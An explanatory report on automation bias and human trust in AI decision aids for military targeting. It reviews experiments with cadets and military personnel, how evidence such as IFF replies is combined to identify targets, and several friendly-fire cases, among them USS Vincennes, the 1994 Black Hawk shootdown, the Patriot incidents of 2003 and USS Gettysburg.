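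Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, then checked participants' switches against the right answers. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted only the easier rounds with an AI adviser, because in the harder rounds a hidden feature could make it impossible to tell whether the advice was right.

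| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 143 | 20 |
| The same, as a share of all rounds counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Predicted rate when the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch when the advice was right | 718 | 229 |
| The same, as a share of all rounds counted | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The 9.0% and 3.9% are shares of all rounds, including those in which the AI was right. The AI was wrong in about half the rounds, so the rates roughly double when only those rounds count. The resulting rates, 18.2% for civilians (95% confidence interval 15.0% to 21.3%) and 8.3% for cadets (4.4% to 12.1%), are also adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI. The two intervals do not overlap. These rates come closer to what matters at a weapon console, which is how likely the operator is to accept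 wrong advice.

Kahn and colleagues define "algorithm aversion" as a failure to switch to correct advice, and conclude that it was equally common in both groups and far more common than automation bias. This conclusion is doubtful because their total seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer. The 702 civilians had five easier rounds each, and the adviser was an AI in four-ninths of them, which makes 1,560 rounds, close to the 1,592 counted. If so, someone who was right, saw that the AI agreed and kept their answer would count as averse to algorithms.

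This matters because the cadets were much better at the task. They identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, against 52% for the civilians, so correct advice would usually have agreed with what they had already answered. Suppose that each group's first answers in the counted rounds were as accurate as in practice, and that the advice was right exactly half the time. Then the rates at which people gave in to advice that contradicted them look like this:

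| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right, advice wrong: switched | about 35% | about 10% |
| First answer wrong, advice right: switched | about 20% | about 50% |

On this estimate, the cadets were better than the civilians at both rejecting bad advice and accepting good advice. The figures are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit and the 50% rests on only about 60 rounds. They still show that the matching 45% figures do not establish equal distrust of machines. Kahn and colleagues note that their measure cannot fully separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

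It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI helped, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI, but they also took the test three years after the civilians, and fewer than half of the cadets invited completed it. Encouragingly, the cadets switched nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still being tested, and made little distinction between AI and human advisers. The civilians in the comparison group made no significant distinction of either kind.

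### A replica targeting system

In *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026), Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky studied a decision much closer to an actual attack. They built a detailed replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The participants were more willing to approve strikes based on intelligence from human analysts than on intelligence from a machine, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

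Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract, which calls this "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion". A sample of 2,015 people can provide strong evidence of even a modest difference, so the phrase does not mean that most participants rejected the machine's advice.

Preferring a human source is algorithm aversion in the usual sense only if the machine's advice was better. If the human analysts were more reliable, preferring them would be sensible. An officer who approves fewer strikes recommended by the machine than by humans could still be approving too many from both.

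Comparing approval rates can make an officer look safer than one who is better at spotting mistaken strikes. Suppose a system recommends 100 strikes and 20 are mistaken. An officer who dislikes machines refuses 30% of them regardless of the evidence, stopping 6 mistaken strikes and 24 sound ones. Another officer examines the evidence and refuses 15 mistaken strikes and 5 sound ones. The second officer approves more strikes, 80 against 70, but lets through only 5 mistaken ones, compared with 14 for the first.

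Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky also found that when the system gave information about the basis of its recommendation, aversion fell and participants evaluated the recommendations more thoughtfully. A commenter on Schneier on Security wrote that the scenarios in the second experiment displayed three pieces of source data, and that the preference for human analysts was weaker there.

Whether this makes strikes safer depends on which recommendations people become more willing to accept. An explanation helps if it exposes a weak case, for example by showing that the identification rests on one old phone record. If it makes every recommendation seem more credible, people will approve more mistaken strikes as well as more correct ones. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people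 who know little about AI.

### How far the results conflict

| Experiment | When people saw the advice | How often it was right | Result when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in Skitka's simulator | Before responding | 88 of 100 events | Followed 65% of wrong instructions |
| Radiologists in *Augmentation or erosion* | While rating the image | 38 of 50 images | Correct ratings fell to between 20% and 46%, depending on experience |
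| Civilians in Kahn and colleagues | After giving their own answer | About half the time | Switched in 18% of rounds |
| Cadets in Kahn and colleagues | After giving their own answer | About half the time | Switched in 8% of rounds |

*Black Box Warfare* does not fit in this table because its main result is about approving strikes, not following advice known to be wrong.

Participants in the aircraft test gave their own answer before seeing the advice, which probably kept down the rates at which they followed wrong advice. They had already looked at the aircraft and had an answer to defend. Skitka's students could respond to a message without looking at the gauges. A decision-support system that displays a recommended target is more like Skitka's aid in this respect.

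The other feature was the poor quality of the advice, which was right only half the time. Participants who could recognise the aircraft would have repeatedly seen the AI contradict plain evidence, which gave them good reason to ignore it. No armed force would knowingly field an identification aid that inaccurate. The low rates therefore show that people can resist bad advice after giving their own answer, but much less about how they would treat good advice.

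The cadet experiment also did not test for omission errors, since participants never had to notice something the AI had failed to mention. In Skitka's simulator, these errors rose from 3% to 41% when students had an aid. Being sceptical of an aid's advice does not prevent omission errors, because they happen when the aid gives none.

The consequences of refusing also differ. A participant who rejects a hypothetical strike loses nothing, and Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. This would encourage caution in *Black Box Warfare*, especially when the scenario mentions civilian deaths. In a real campaign, commanders may press for more targets, and refusing may leave an armed enemy free to attack. To the pilots who shut down their engine, ignoring a fire warning seemed the dangerous choice.

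The same people can trust a machine both too much and too little during the same task. Carragher and Hancock (2022) ran five experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same face, helped by a simulated recognition system that was more than 90% accurate. They performed better with the system's help, but never as well as the system alone. They often failed to correct its errors, even on pairs that people normally find easy, and they overruled many of its correct decisions.

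Operators who are averse to machine advice on average may therefore still show automation bias in the cases that matter most. An officer might reject sound recommendations about crowded buildings because the stakes seem high, but accept an unsound one about an isolated house because nothing on the screen looks unusual.

### Repeated work with a mostly correct system

The cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on the whole survey, but crews may use one system for months and see it get hundreds of cases right before it makes a serious error.

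Schuler and Yang followed 41 people through four stages of a task in which they tracked a target and looked for threats with an imperfect aid. As participants gained experience, they became more likely to act when the aid raised an alarm and more likely to do nothing when it did not. A significant number ended up using the aid in an extreme way. Participants' scores also rose, so part of their growing dependence was justified, because the aid was usually worth following.

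Longer use could also produce distrust. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people became more suspicious of a normally reliable system after it failed. Whether a crew comes to trust or distrust a system may depend on whether it finds out about the errors. A battery crew that misses a drone usually learns of it quickly from the impact. An intelligence officer who approves a strike on the wrong house may never hear about the mistake, and will then overestimate the system's accuracy.

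With long experience, people also become habituated to warnings and overlook rare problems, as researchers have found in studies of security warnings and visual searches. Both effects would tend to raise error rates above those in a ten-round test. *Black Box Warfare* mentions reports from Gaza of officers approving targets in as little as 20 seconds, and a short experiment cannot show whether its cautious participants would remain as cautious after several weeks of such work.

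Testing this with an aid that is rarely wrong would take a very large experiment. The cadets faced wrong advice in roughly 260 of 516 rounds. With an aid that erred once in 200 recommendations, researchers would need about 52,000 decisions to observe as many errors. They could plant extra errors to save time, but participants would then be working with a less reliable aid and might check it more carefully.

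## How is a target authenticated by several independent checks?

Most of the experiments on automation bias gave people advice from a single aid, but armed forces try not to identify a target from a single source, because every kind of evidence fails in some circumstances. Several checks together can be much more reliable than any one of them, provided they do not all fail in the same circumstances.

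### The kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Coded reply (IFF) | An aircraft, ship or vehicle carries friendly equipment | Friends with broken or missing equipment do not reply |
| Position reports from friendly forces | Where friendly units think they are | A lost unit reports the wrong place, and a late report gives an old one |
| Recognition from radar, heat or images | What type of object it is | Enemies, allies and civilians may use the same type |
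| Behaviour and flight path | Whether it moves like an attacker or an airliner | A lost or damaged friendly aircraft can move like an attacker |
| Human observation | Details that software may miss, such as a raised white flag | Distance, darkness and fear distort what people see |
| Lists of protected sites | A hospital or school stands at certain coordinates | The list may be out of date, and it cannot cover a moving ambulance |

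Different kinds of evidence can partly replace one another. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote *Who Goes There* (1993) for the US Congress after the 1991 Gulf War, in which friendly fire caused 24% of American combat deaths. The report describes a computer simulation of land combat in which friendly fire disappeared if forces had either perfect knowledge of where everyone was or perfect IFF. Real forces have neither, so they combine imperfect versions of both.

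One measurement is rarely enough to identify a target. Radar, for example, can recognize a jet engine because its spinning blades slightly change the frequency of the waves they reflect, in a pattern characteristic of that engine. But the pattern identifies only the engine. The Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport use the same engine, while F-16 fighters have flown with more than one type.

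Even correctly identifying the type of a tank or aircraft may not show whose side it is on. In the Gulf War, Syria fought alongside the United States with the same Soviet tanks as Iraq, and Iraq flew the same French-made aircraft as France. The American armed services agreed that no single measurement would be enough to identify an enemy, according to the Office of Technology Assessment.

### What an IFF reply proves

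Identification friend or foe (IFF) works like a password exchange. In the American Mark XII system, a radar detects an aircraft and a transmitter pointing the same way sends it a coded question. If the aircraft is friendly, its transponder (a radio that answers automatically) checks the code. It replies only if the code is valid, and its coded reply appears on the radar screen beside the aircraft. Newer codes have replaced the Mark XII's, but the exchange works the same way.

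Encryption makes it hard for an enemy to fake the reply and pass as a friend, or to fake the question and trick friendly aircraft into revealing themselves. A valid reply is therefore strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, as long as the codes stay secret.

An aircraft's failure to reply to an identification signal is weak evidence that it is hostile. The transponder may be broken or have the wrong code, or the pilot may have turned it off. Several pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that they switched off their Mark XII transponders over enemy territory in the Vietnam War because they feared that a reply would reveal their position. Airliners carry only civilian transponders, which report a flight number and altitude. These replies are not encrypted, so they show only what the sender chose to transmit.

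As with the rifle-mounted aid, the chance that a silent target is hostile depends on who else is nearby. Suppose 70 friendly military aircraft, 28 airliners and 2 enemies are flying over a region. If one friend in ten fails to reply and none of the airliners or enemies reply, only 2 of the 37 silent aircraft, or about 5%, are hostile. Civilians on the ground carry no transponder, so the check cannot distinguish a farmer's truck from an enemy's.

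How a crew treats an aircraft that doesn't reply to IFF depends on its rules of engagement, the orders on when it may fire. An aircraft carrier is so valuable that in wartime its defenders assume an approaching aircraft is hostile unless it proves otherwise. A returning pilot's life may therefore depend on a working transponder. Fighters defending a large area of land with several layers of defence can risk letting an unknown aircraft pass, since another layer may stop it later. They assume it may be friendly until they have positive evidence that it is not. An IFF reply adds little for them, and they most need a way to recognise enemies.

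### Signals for people and places under protection

Hospitals and ambulances have long used a painted emblem, such as the red cross, to show that attackers must spare them. A missile that steers by radar or heat cannot detect the paint. In *A next-generation protective emblem*, Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2024) propose an electronic version that weapons could read automatically.

In one plan for protecting a fixed site such as a hospital, a radar beacon continuously transmits the site's position and a secure code. An approaching weapon receives the signal and uses a database to check whether a protected site is registered at that position and whether the code is genuine. It then sends a short-range signal to an electronic tag at the site. If the tag responds, the weapon breaks off its attack.

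A sequence like this makes protection harder to fake, but it also makes a real hospital more likely to go unrecognised. If the beacon, database and tag each worked 95% of the time, independently, all three would work only 86% of the time (0.95³), so about one in seven attacks on a real hospital would continue. Hinck and colleagues suggest that a person could intervene when a signal is missing, but the weapons that most need an electronic emblem often have no video link to an operator.

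Misuse is the most serious difficulty with an electronic emblem. Fighters have sometimes put the painted emblem on military sites, where witnesses can photograph it. A false radio signal cannot be photographed, and operators may never learn that a drone avoided a target because of one. An electronic emblem would also be more tempting to abuse, because a false one could automatically stop an incoming attack. Even if a person reviewed each case, the delay would give the other side time to escape or shoot down the weapon.

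Hinck and colleagues would guard against this with digital certificates like those that prove a website's identity. A trusted body, such as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), would sign each emblem and could later revoke it. A standard certificate takes up one to two kilobytes, but a simple tag holds only about one. Even if it fits, a certificate proves only who received the emblem, and can't show whether anyone has since moved a command post into the hospital.

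An enemy could also jam the beacon. The signal protects a hospital only from attackers who want to spare it, because a government could build weapons that ignore it. In 2015, American aircraft destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. Hinck and colleagues cite this as one of several attacks on medical sites, some of which had sent their coordinates to the warring parties.

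Most people who are not fighting would have no signal to send. For them, Hinck and colleagues propose software that recognises from camera images when someone is wounded or surrendering, though they acknowledge that fighters could learn to imitate the right posture. They also suggest putting an electronic tag on every portable weapon in the world, so that a person without a tag would count as protected. This reverses the usual problem with IFF, because the lack of a signal would make a person safer, but it would also give every fighter a strong reason to remove the tag.

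The ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* explains that the organization's own digital emblem would signal legal protection in cyberspace, for example to someone about to attack a hospital's computers. A missile's sensors would not detect it. The ICRC launched the project's second phase on 9 July 2026, according to the Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026), and Swissinfo reports that testing will take several years.

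### How this differs from logging in

The 2025 login rules from NIST, the US standards agency, require proof of two distinct factors, such as a password and a phone, for the middle level of security. The second factor helps because someone who guesses the password still doesn't have the user's phone.

A person logging in wants the system to recognise them and has already set up a password and phone with it. A target may be hiding, pretending to be something else or unaware that anyone is watching, and no one has registered its identity in advance, so the crew has to infer it from what the sensors detect. IFF is the target check most like a login, because friendly forces install the equipment and load the codes before they set out.

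A failed check also has worse consequences in a weapon than in a login system. A user who loses their phone cannot log in and has to call the help desk, while a friendly pilot whose transponder fails may be shot down. A login system can safely reject everyone it cannot identify, but a weapon that attacked everyone it could not identify would kill many bystanders.

The rule for combining evidence should depend on what the evidence is for. It makes sense to require several signs that an object is hostile before attacking it, but one good sign that it is friendly or protected should usually be enough to stop an attack. If two proofs of friendliness were required, a friend with one broken identification device would be in danger.

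One deception can also defeat two login factors. A fake website can ask a user for their password and the code on their phone, then pass both to the real site. NIST therefore requires services at this level to offer a method that resists such fake sites. Adding another code would not help if the user could type it into the same fake page.

### A worked example

Suppose a crew is tracking 1,000 objects in the air, of which 10 are hostile. A radar check correctly flags 95% of hostile objects and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On average it flags:

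- 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 hostile objects
- 990 × 0.05 = 49.5 other objects

Only 9.5 of the 59 flagged objects, or about 16%, are hostile. The check is accurate, but there are so many harmless objects that false alarms outnumber correct detections.

Now suppose the crew treats an object as hostile only if an infrared check, which is just as accurate, flags it too. If the two checks err independently, both of them flag:

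- 10 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.025 hostile objects
- 990 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.475 other objects

About 78% of these are hostile (9.025 ÷ 11.5). But the crew misses 0.975 of the 10 hostile objects, nearly twice the 0.5 it would miss with the radar check alone.

The result is much worse if the infrared check tends to repeat the radar check's mistakes. Suppose the infrared check also flags half of the harmless objects that the radar check flagged, while the pair still detects 9.025 of the hostile ones. Then both checks flag 24.75 harmless objects, and only about 27% of the objects flagged by both are hostile (9.025 ÷ 33.775).

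| Share of the radar check's false alarms that the infrared check repeats | Harmless objects flagged by both | Share of flagged objects that are hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 2.5 | 78% |
| 10% | 5.0 | 65% |
| 50% | 24.8 | 27% |
| 100% | 49.5 | 15% |

The infrared check wrongly flags 5% of harmless objects in every row of this table. Engineers who tested each device separately would therefore get the same results in all four cases. To find out whether the checks are independent, engineers have to test both on the same objects and count how often both are wrong about the same object.

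The same calculation is simpler with odds. Each check multiplies the odds that an object is hostile by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(flag if hostile) ÷ P(flag if harmless)

The odds that an object is a target start at 10 to 990. A positive radar check multiplies them by 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19, and a positive result from an independent infrared check multiplies them by 19 again. If the infrared check repeats half of the radar's false alarms, it multiplies the odds by only 0.95 ÷ 0.50 = 1.9.

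The proportion of hostile objects matters too. If 500 of the 1,000 objects were hostile, 95% of those the radar check flagged would be hostile, instead of 16%. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that when the United States controls the air, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is probably friendly. In those conditions, a check that performed well in a trial with equal numbers of friends and enemies could produce mostly false alarms.

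Designers can reduce missed enemies by requiring two out of three checks to agree. With three independent checks of the same accuracy, this rule would flag 9.9 of the 10 hostile objects and 7.2 of the 990 others, so about 58% of the flagged objects would be hostile. The rule would miss far fewer enemies than one requiring both of two checks to agree, but it would flag nearly three times as many harmless objects.

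According to Hinck and colleagues, the SMArt 155, a German artillery munition, searches an area about 150 metres in radius and compares what it finds with three criteria: shape, material and temperature. It attacks an object that meets two of them, without asking a person to confirm. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes this general method as matching sensor data against a target profile that the operators defined in advance.

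The three criteria may be good at telling a tank from a rock or a burning car, but they are much less useful for telling an enemy's vehicle from an ambulance. Hinck and colleagues show two British armoured vehicles of the same model, one for engineers and one for medics, that differ mainly in a small painted emblem. Both probably have the same shape, metal and engine heat, so if the medics' vehicle passed as a target on one criterion, it would probably pass on all three.

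### Why checks that look separate fail together

A common-cause failure often starts in something that the checks share but nobody counted as part of them.

Several checks can share an error if they rely on the same map or database. Suppose an old file lists a building as a barracks, although it is now a clinic. A drone confirms that the building is at the listed coordinates, and an analyst confirms that it matches the photograph in the file. Both are right, but neither has checked whether soldiers still live there. A list of protected sites would not catch the error if it came from the same old file.

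If two programs analyse pictures from the same camera, smoke or a dirty lens can mislead both. Programs can also share training data, the examples from which they learned to recognise objects. The advocacy group ARI warned in 2026 that software trained on overhead images of Houston would not perform well in Russia or Germany, where the landscape is different, and that such software can be confidently wrong without operators noticing. If two companies trained their programs on the same images, the programs might agree only because they had learned the same mistake.

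A single navigation error can make a friendly vehicle look like an enemy on three checks at once, because a lost crew is likely to be in the wrong place, move in the wrong direction and report the wrong position. During the Gulf War, American troops mistook some of their own lost armoured vehicles for Iraqi ones because the vehicles were cutting across the general direction of advance.

Good evidence can also end up attached to the wrong object. Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, considers a hostile aircraft and a civilian one whose tracks cross on a radar screen. Once they separate, the radar may be unable to tell which is which. If the software keeps the old labels, the evidence gathered about the hostile aircraft may count against the civilian one.

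Farrell's solution gives both tracks both possible identities until new evidence distinguishes them. If an image then shows that one is civilian, the software concludes that the other is hostile. This saves time, but it depends on the original identification being correct. If both aircraft were civilian from the start, correctly identifying one as an airliner would lead the software to label the other as an enemy.

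People also bring shared beliefs to the evidence. The Office of Technology Assessment describes training exercises in which air-defence crews who had just come under attack were much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile. When everyone in a control room expects an attack, an ambiguous turn and a missing IFF reply can both look like confirmation. A ship's crew may also mistake their own guess for independent support if they tell another ship that a track is hostile and that ship repeats the report over a shared network.

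Deception is the hardest common cause to allow for, because an enemy chooses it to defeat the checks. A good decoy may imitate a real vehicle's appearance and heat, so that cameras and infrared sensors give the same wrong answer. Error rates from ordinary tests are of little use for predicting how often this will happen. It helps to include evidence that is hard to fake in the same way, such as where the object came from.

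### When the combined answer hides a disagreement

Software that combines evidence can make a weak case look certain. Farrell illustrates this with two doctors. One thinks a patient's headaches are 99% likely to be migraine and 1% likely to be a stroke. The other thinks they are 99% likely to come from allergies and 1% likely to be a stroke. Two common mathematical methods, Bayesian inference and Dempster–Shafer theory, discard the combinations in which the doctors disagree. Stroke is the only diagnosis that both consider possible, so these methods give it a probability of 100%:

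(0.01 × 0.01) ÷ (1 − 0.9999) = 1

Farrell uses another method, the transferable belief model, which keeps the disagreement in the result. It assigns 0.01% to stroke and 99.99% to some diagnosis that neither doctor considered. For a missile crew, a figure like this would be a warning that the list of possible identities is incomplete, that a sensor is faulty, or that the evidence comes from two different objects.

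The warning can still disappear before it reaches the crew, because the model turns its results into probabilities for a decision by dividing by the share of belief on which the sources agree. In the doctors' case this share is 0.01%, so the probability of a stroke goes back to 100%. The display therefore has to show how much the sources disagree, as well as the most likely identity.

NATO's standard *Identification Data Combining Process* (2009) has a chapter on how to combine sources that depend on one another. A newer edition has since replaced this one.

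### When a human reviewer counts as a check

A reviewer who sees only the label "hostile" and a confidence score is not an independent check on the machine. If the reviewer rejects a fifth of the radar check's flags at random, 7.6 hostile and 39.6 harmless objects remain. The hostile share is still 16%, but the reviewer has rejected about two real enemies. The odds that a flagged object is hostile have been multiplied by 1. A reviewer who approves everything also leaves the odds unchanged, but rejects no real enemies.

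Seeing the original image helps a reviewer, who may notice something the software was not trained to recognise, such as children near a vehicle. But the reviewer and the software would still be using the same camera, and a blurred picture could mislead both. The reviewer is more independent if they can also consult a source the software did not use, such as an airline timetable or a soldier who can see the target. It also helps if they form their own view before seeing the machine's label, as participants did in the aircraft-identification experiments with the lowest rates of automation bias.

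The Office of Technology Assessment judged that a 90% reliable identification device would be good enough as a final check on top of existing procedures, but disastrous as a replacement for them. Automation bias can turn the device into a replacement without anyone deciding that it should be one, because crews may stop looking for themselves if the device is usually right.

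## How have identification checks failed in operations?

American forces have shot down the wrong aircraft several times despite having more than one way to identify it. Investigators have published enough detail on four such cases, from 1988 to 2024, to compare the results of the checks with what the people firing believed.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar, displayed them and controlled the missiles. Investigators under Rear Admiral William Fogarty could compare the crew's testimony with the data Aegis recorded, and they reported their findings in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

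The crew had at least seven ways to judge what the aircraft was.

| Check | What the records showed | What the captain heard or believed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to about 12,950 feet at launch | Descending |
| Speed | About 385 knots at launch, slightly fast for a climbing Airbus | Accelerating towards the ship |
| IFF | A civilian code throughout | A military code that Iranian F-14 fighters used |
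| Flight path | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, about 3 miles from its centre | Off the line that airliners normally followed |
| Radar signals from the aircraft | None detected | None, but an F-14 can fly with its radar off |
| Airline timetable | Flight 655 left 27 minutes late | No airliner due to leave at that time |
| Radio warnings | No answer | The aircraft was ignoring warnings |

The belief that the airliner was an F-14 began with a military IFF code wrongly attributed to it. An operator sent an IFF query to the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. His device accepted replies only from a distance that he had to set by hand, and it stayed set to the airport for almost 90 seconds as the airliner flew away. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the code, since the weather that day carried radio signals unusually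 far. The operator announced an F-14, but the code never reappeared, and the main Aegis system never linked it to the airliner.

The crew had reasons to think the aircraft could be an F-14. Iran had recently moved some F-14s to Bandar Abbas, commanders had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday, and the Vincennes was already in a gun battle with Iranian boats. American ships in the area had issued 150 radio challenges in the previous month, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners.

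In the last half-minute before Captain Will Rogers decided to fire, a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending, although the petty officer's own screen showed it climbing. Navy medical experts suggested that the cause was "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort information to fit what they expect. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the petty officer had read out the shrinking distance to the aircraft and listeners had mistaken the numbers for altitude. Other crew members also remembered a descent, but their memories are weak evidence because one altitude they recalled, 7,800 feet, was the airliner's height as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

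Nobody corrected the report. Rogers's main adviser on air threats passed it on without checking their own console, which would have shown the climb. Rogers was concentrating on the boats, and the large screens at the captain's position could not display altitude. When an officer called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. The admiral who agreed to the attack had no live data from the ship and relied on the crew's identification. The airliner's pilots were probably too busy with the climb to monitor the emergency frequency.

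An operator on the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, recalled recognising the plane as a routine "Haj" flight, the crews' name for this service, and telling a senior officer, who did not remember hearing it. Even after the attack, the Pentagon at first wrongly told the public that the plane had been diving outside its normal corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

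### Two Black Hawks over Iraq, 1994

On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a report by Congress's investigative agency, the GAO, reviewed the Air Force's inquiry.

The fighter pilots had a daily flight schedule, their own IFF equipment, and help from the crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft monitoring the zone. They also had to identify unknown aircraft by eye. Standing orders required them to report any interception of an unidentified aircraft to a command officer on the AWACS, who could stop it.

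The schedule gave no flight times for the helicopters. The F-15 pilots said their IFF equipment gave them no lasting friendly reply, but the AWACS was receiving friendly replies from the same helicopters, starting about seven minutes before the attack. Those replies became continuous, until the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the screen for the AWACS crew to tell their replies apart. The crew also knew that Black Hawks had entered the zone, but when the pilots twice reported unknown contacts, nobody told them about the helicopters.

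Each pilot then made one pass. The lead pilot looked for three to four seconds and mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hind helicopters, whose weapons hang from small wings much as the Black Hawks' extra fuel tanks did. His wingman looked for two to three seconds and could not identify them, but did not say so when the lead pilot asked for confirmation. The lead pilot therefore did not know that the second check had failed.

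The cause of the fighters' IFF failure remains uncertain. The president of the Air Force's investigation board blamed the Black Hawks' use of a code meant for flights outside the zone. GAO rejected this explanation because, at the settings the lead pilot described for some of the attempts, the equipment should have displayed a reply regardless of the code. Tests of the lead aircraft's equipment found no fault that would explain the failure. On the day of the attack, the lead pilot reported an initial friendly reply in the encrypted mode. Nine days later, the pilot testified that the reply had lasted only a second and attributed it to an equipment anomaly.

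The pilots believed that no friendly aircraft could be in the zone, because fighters were supposed to search it before anyone else entered. Helicopters already inside therefore seemed to be foreign. The lead pilot told GAO that the helicopters showed no Iraqi flag and did nothing hostile, but that they were in the middle of Iraq.

The pilots never called the command officer. That officer heard about the interception over the radio but did not intervene, because the officer thought the pilots had not yet committed to an attack. About a week earlier, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored a similar officer's order to break off an interception. The director of operations had then told the F-15 unit's representative that such orders were final. The task force's commander thought the F-15 pilots had hurried because of rivalry with F-16 pilots, two of whom were due to arrive 10 to 15 minutes later.

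That motive is hard to prove, but the pilots had plenty of time. According to the mission's director, the fighters could have returned to Turkish airspace, refuelled and come back before the slow helicopters could have left the zone. The wingman later told GAO, "We should have taken another pass".

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The most detailed reports are classified, but a Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board (2005), published a summary. Hawley (2007) drew on the Army's classified investigation to explain how people contributed to the failures in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*.

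Patriot's software classified each track, and encrypted IFF was supposed to identify friendly aircraft. Operators supervised the firing, and links to headquarters and other radars could provide a wider picture. The software misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board found that IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, faulty IFF was a particular factor in the loss of the Tornado. The links between air-defence systems were so weak that a battery could be almost alone.

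The operators believed that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. Earlier tests had shown that it could, but Hawley found that their training did not include this knowledge. The Army taught crews to react quickly and trust the system, and its investigators criticised the training for relying on "rote drills". The crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds to decide.

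The shots went ahead because the software misclassified the aircraft, the independent checks were weak, and the operating procedure was largely automatic. The Army had designed that procedure for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had misclassified just one flight in 20,500 as a missile, it would have produced two false targets alongside the nine real ones. This is not a measured error rate, because many flights never came near a battery and crews may have rejected other false targets. But it shows how software that almost always classifies aircraft correctly could still contribute to two wrongful shots in 11 engagements, or 18%.

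In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. The problems continued after the war. Hawley reports that simulated friendly-fire incidents were still too common when the Army tested new Patriot software in 2006.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F that was returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman over the Red Sea. A missile narrowly missed a second jet, and nobody suffered a major injury. The Navy released its findings on 4 December 2025, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a 152-page report that traces the shootdown to errors that night and to a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

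The cruiser's crew had IFF, the ship's radar, the Link 16 data network, and the picture from an E-2D radar aircraft. All four had faults or limits that night, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. Link 16, for example, worked only intermittently. The crew changed shifts while the jets were returning, and the new operators did not know that IFF was malfunctioning, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Their screens showed the jets as unknown, although the Navy found "multiple data points" that should have identified them as friendly.

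An operator who did not know about the fault would have treated a missing reply as strong evidence that an aircraft was hostile, when it was no evidence at all. Suppose that one friendly aircraft in ten normally fails to reply and that enemies never reply. A missing reply then multiplies the odds that an aircraft is hostile by ten (1 ÷ 0.1). If the ship's equipment is receiving no replies at all, friends and enemies are equally silent, and a missing reply does not change the odds (1 ÷ 1).

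The crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The carrier's group had struck Houthi targets and then spent hours fighting off drones and missiles. Soon after the shooting began, someone on a voice circuit called, "Stop shooting at us." By the time commanders recognised the mistake, it was too late to give "Bittersweet", the Navy's code word for possible friendly fire.

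The Navy blamed poor joint training, a lack of cohesion in the carrier's group and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", in a statement quoted by Janes. Forceful backup means that crew members speak up firmly when they think a colleague is making a mistake. The crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire, according to a Business Insider article that Ubirata Online reposted.

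### Too much trust in the machine, or too little?

Patriot is the usual example of people trusting a machine too much. SpaceNews summarised the Defense Science Board as finding that the system had too much autonomy. Vincennes is often the opposite example. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported in 1988 that leaked findings blamed the operators, and Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner but the crew rejected the identification.

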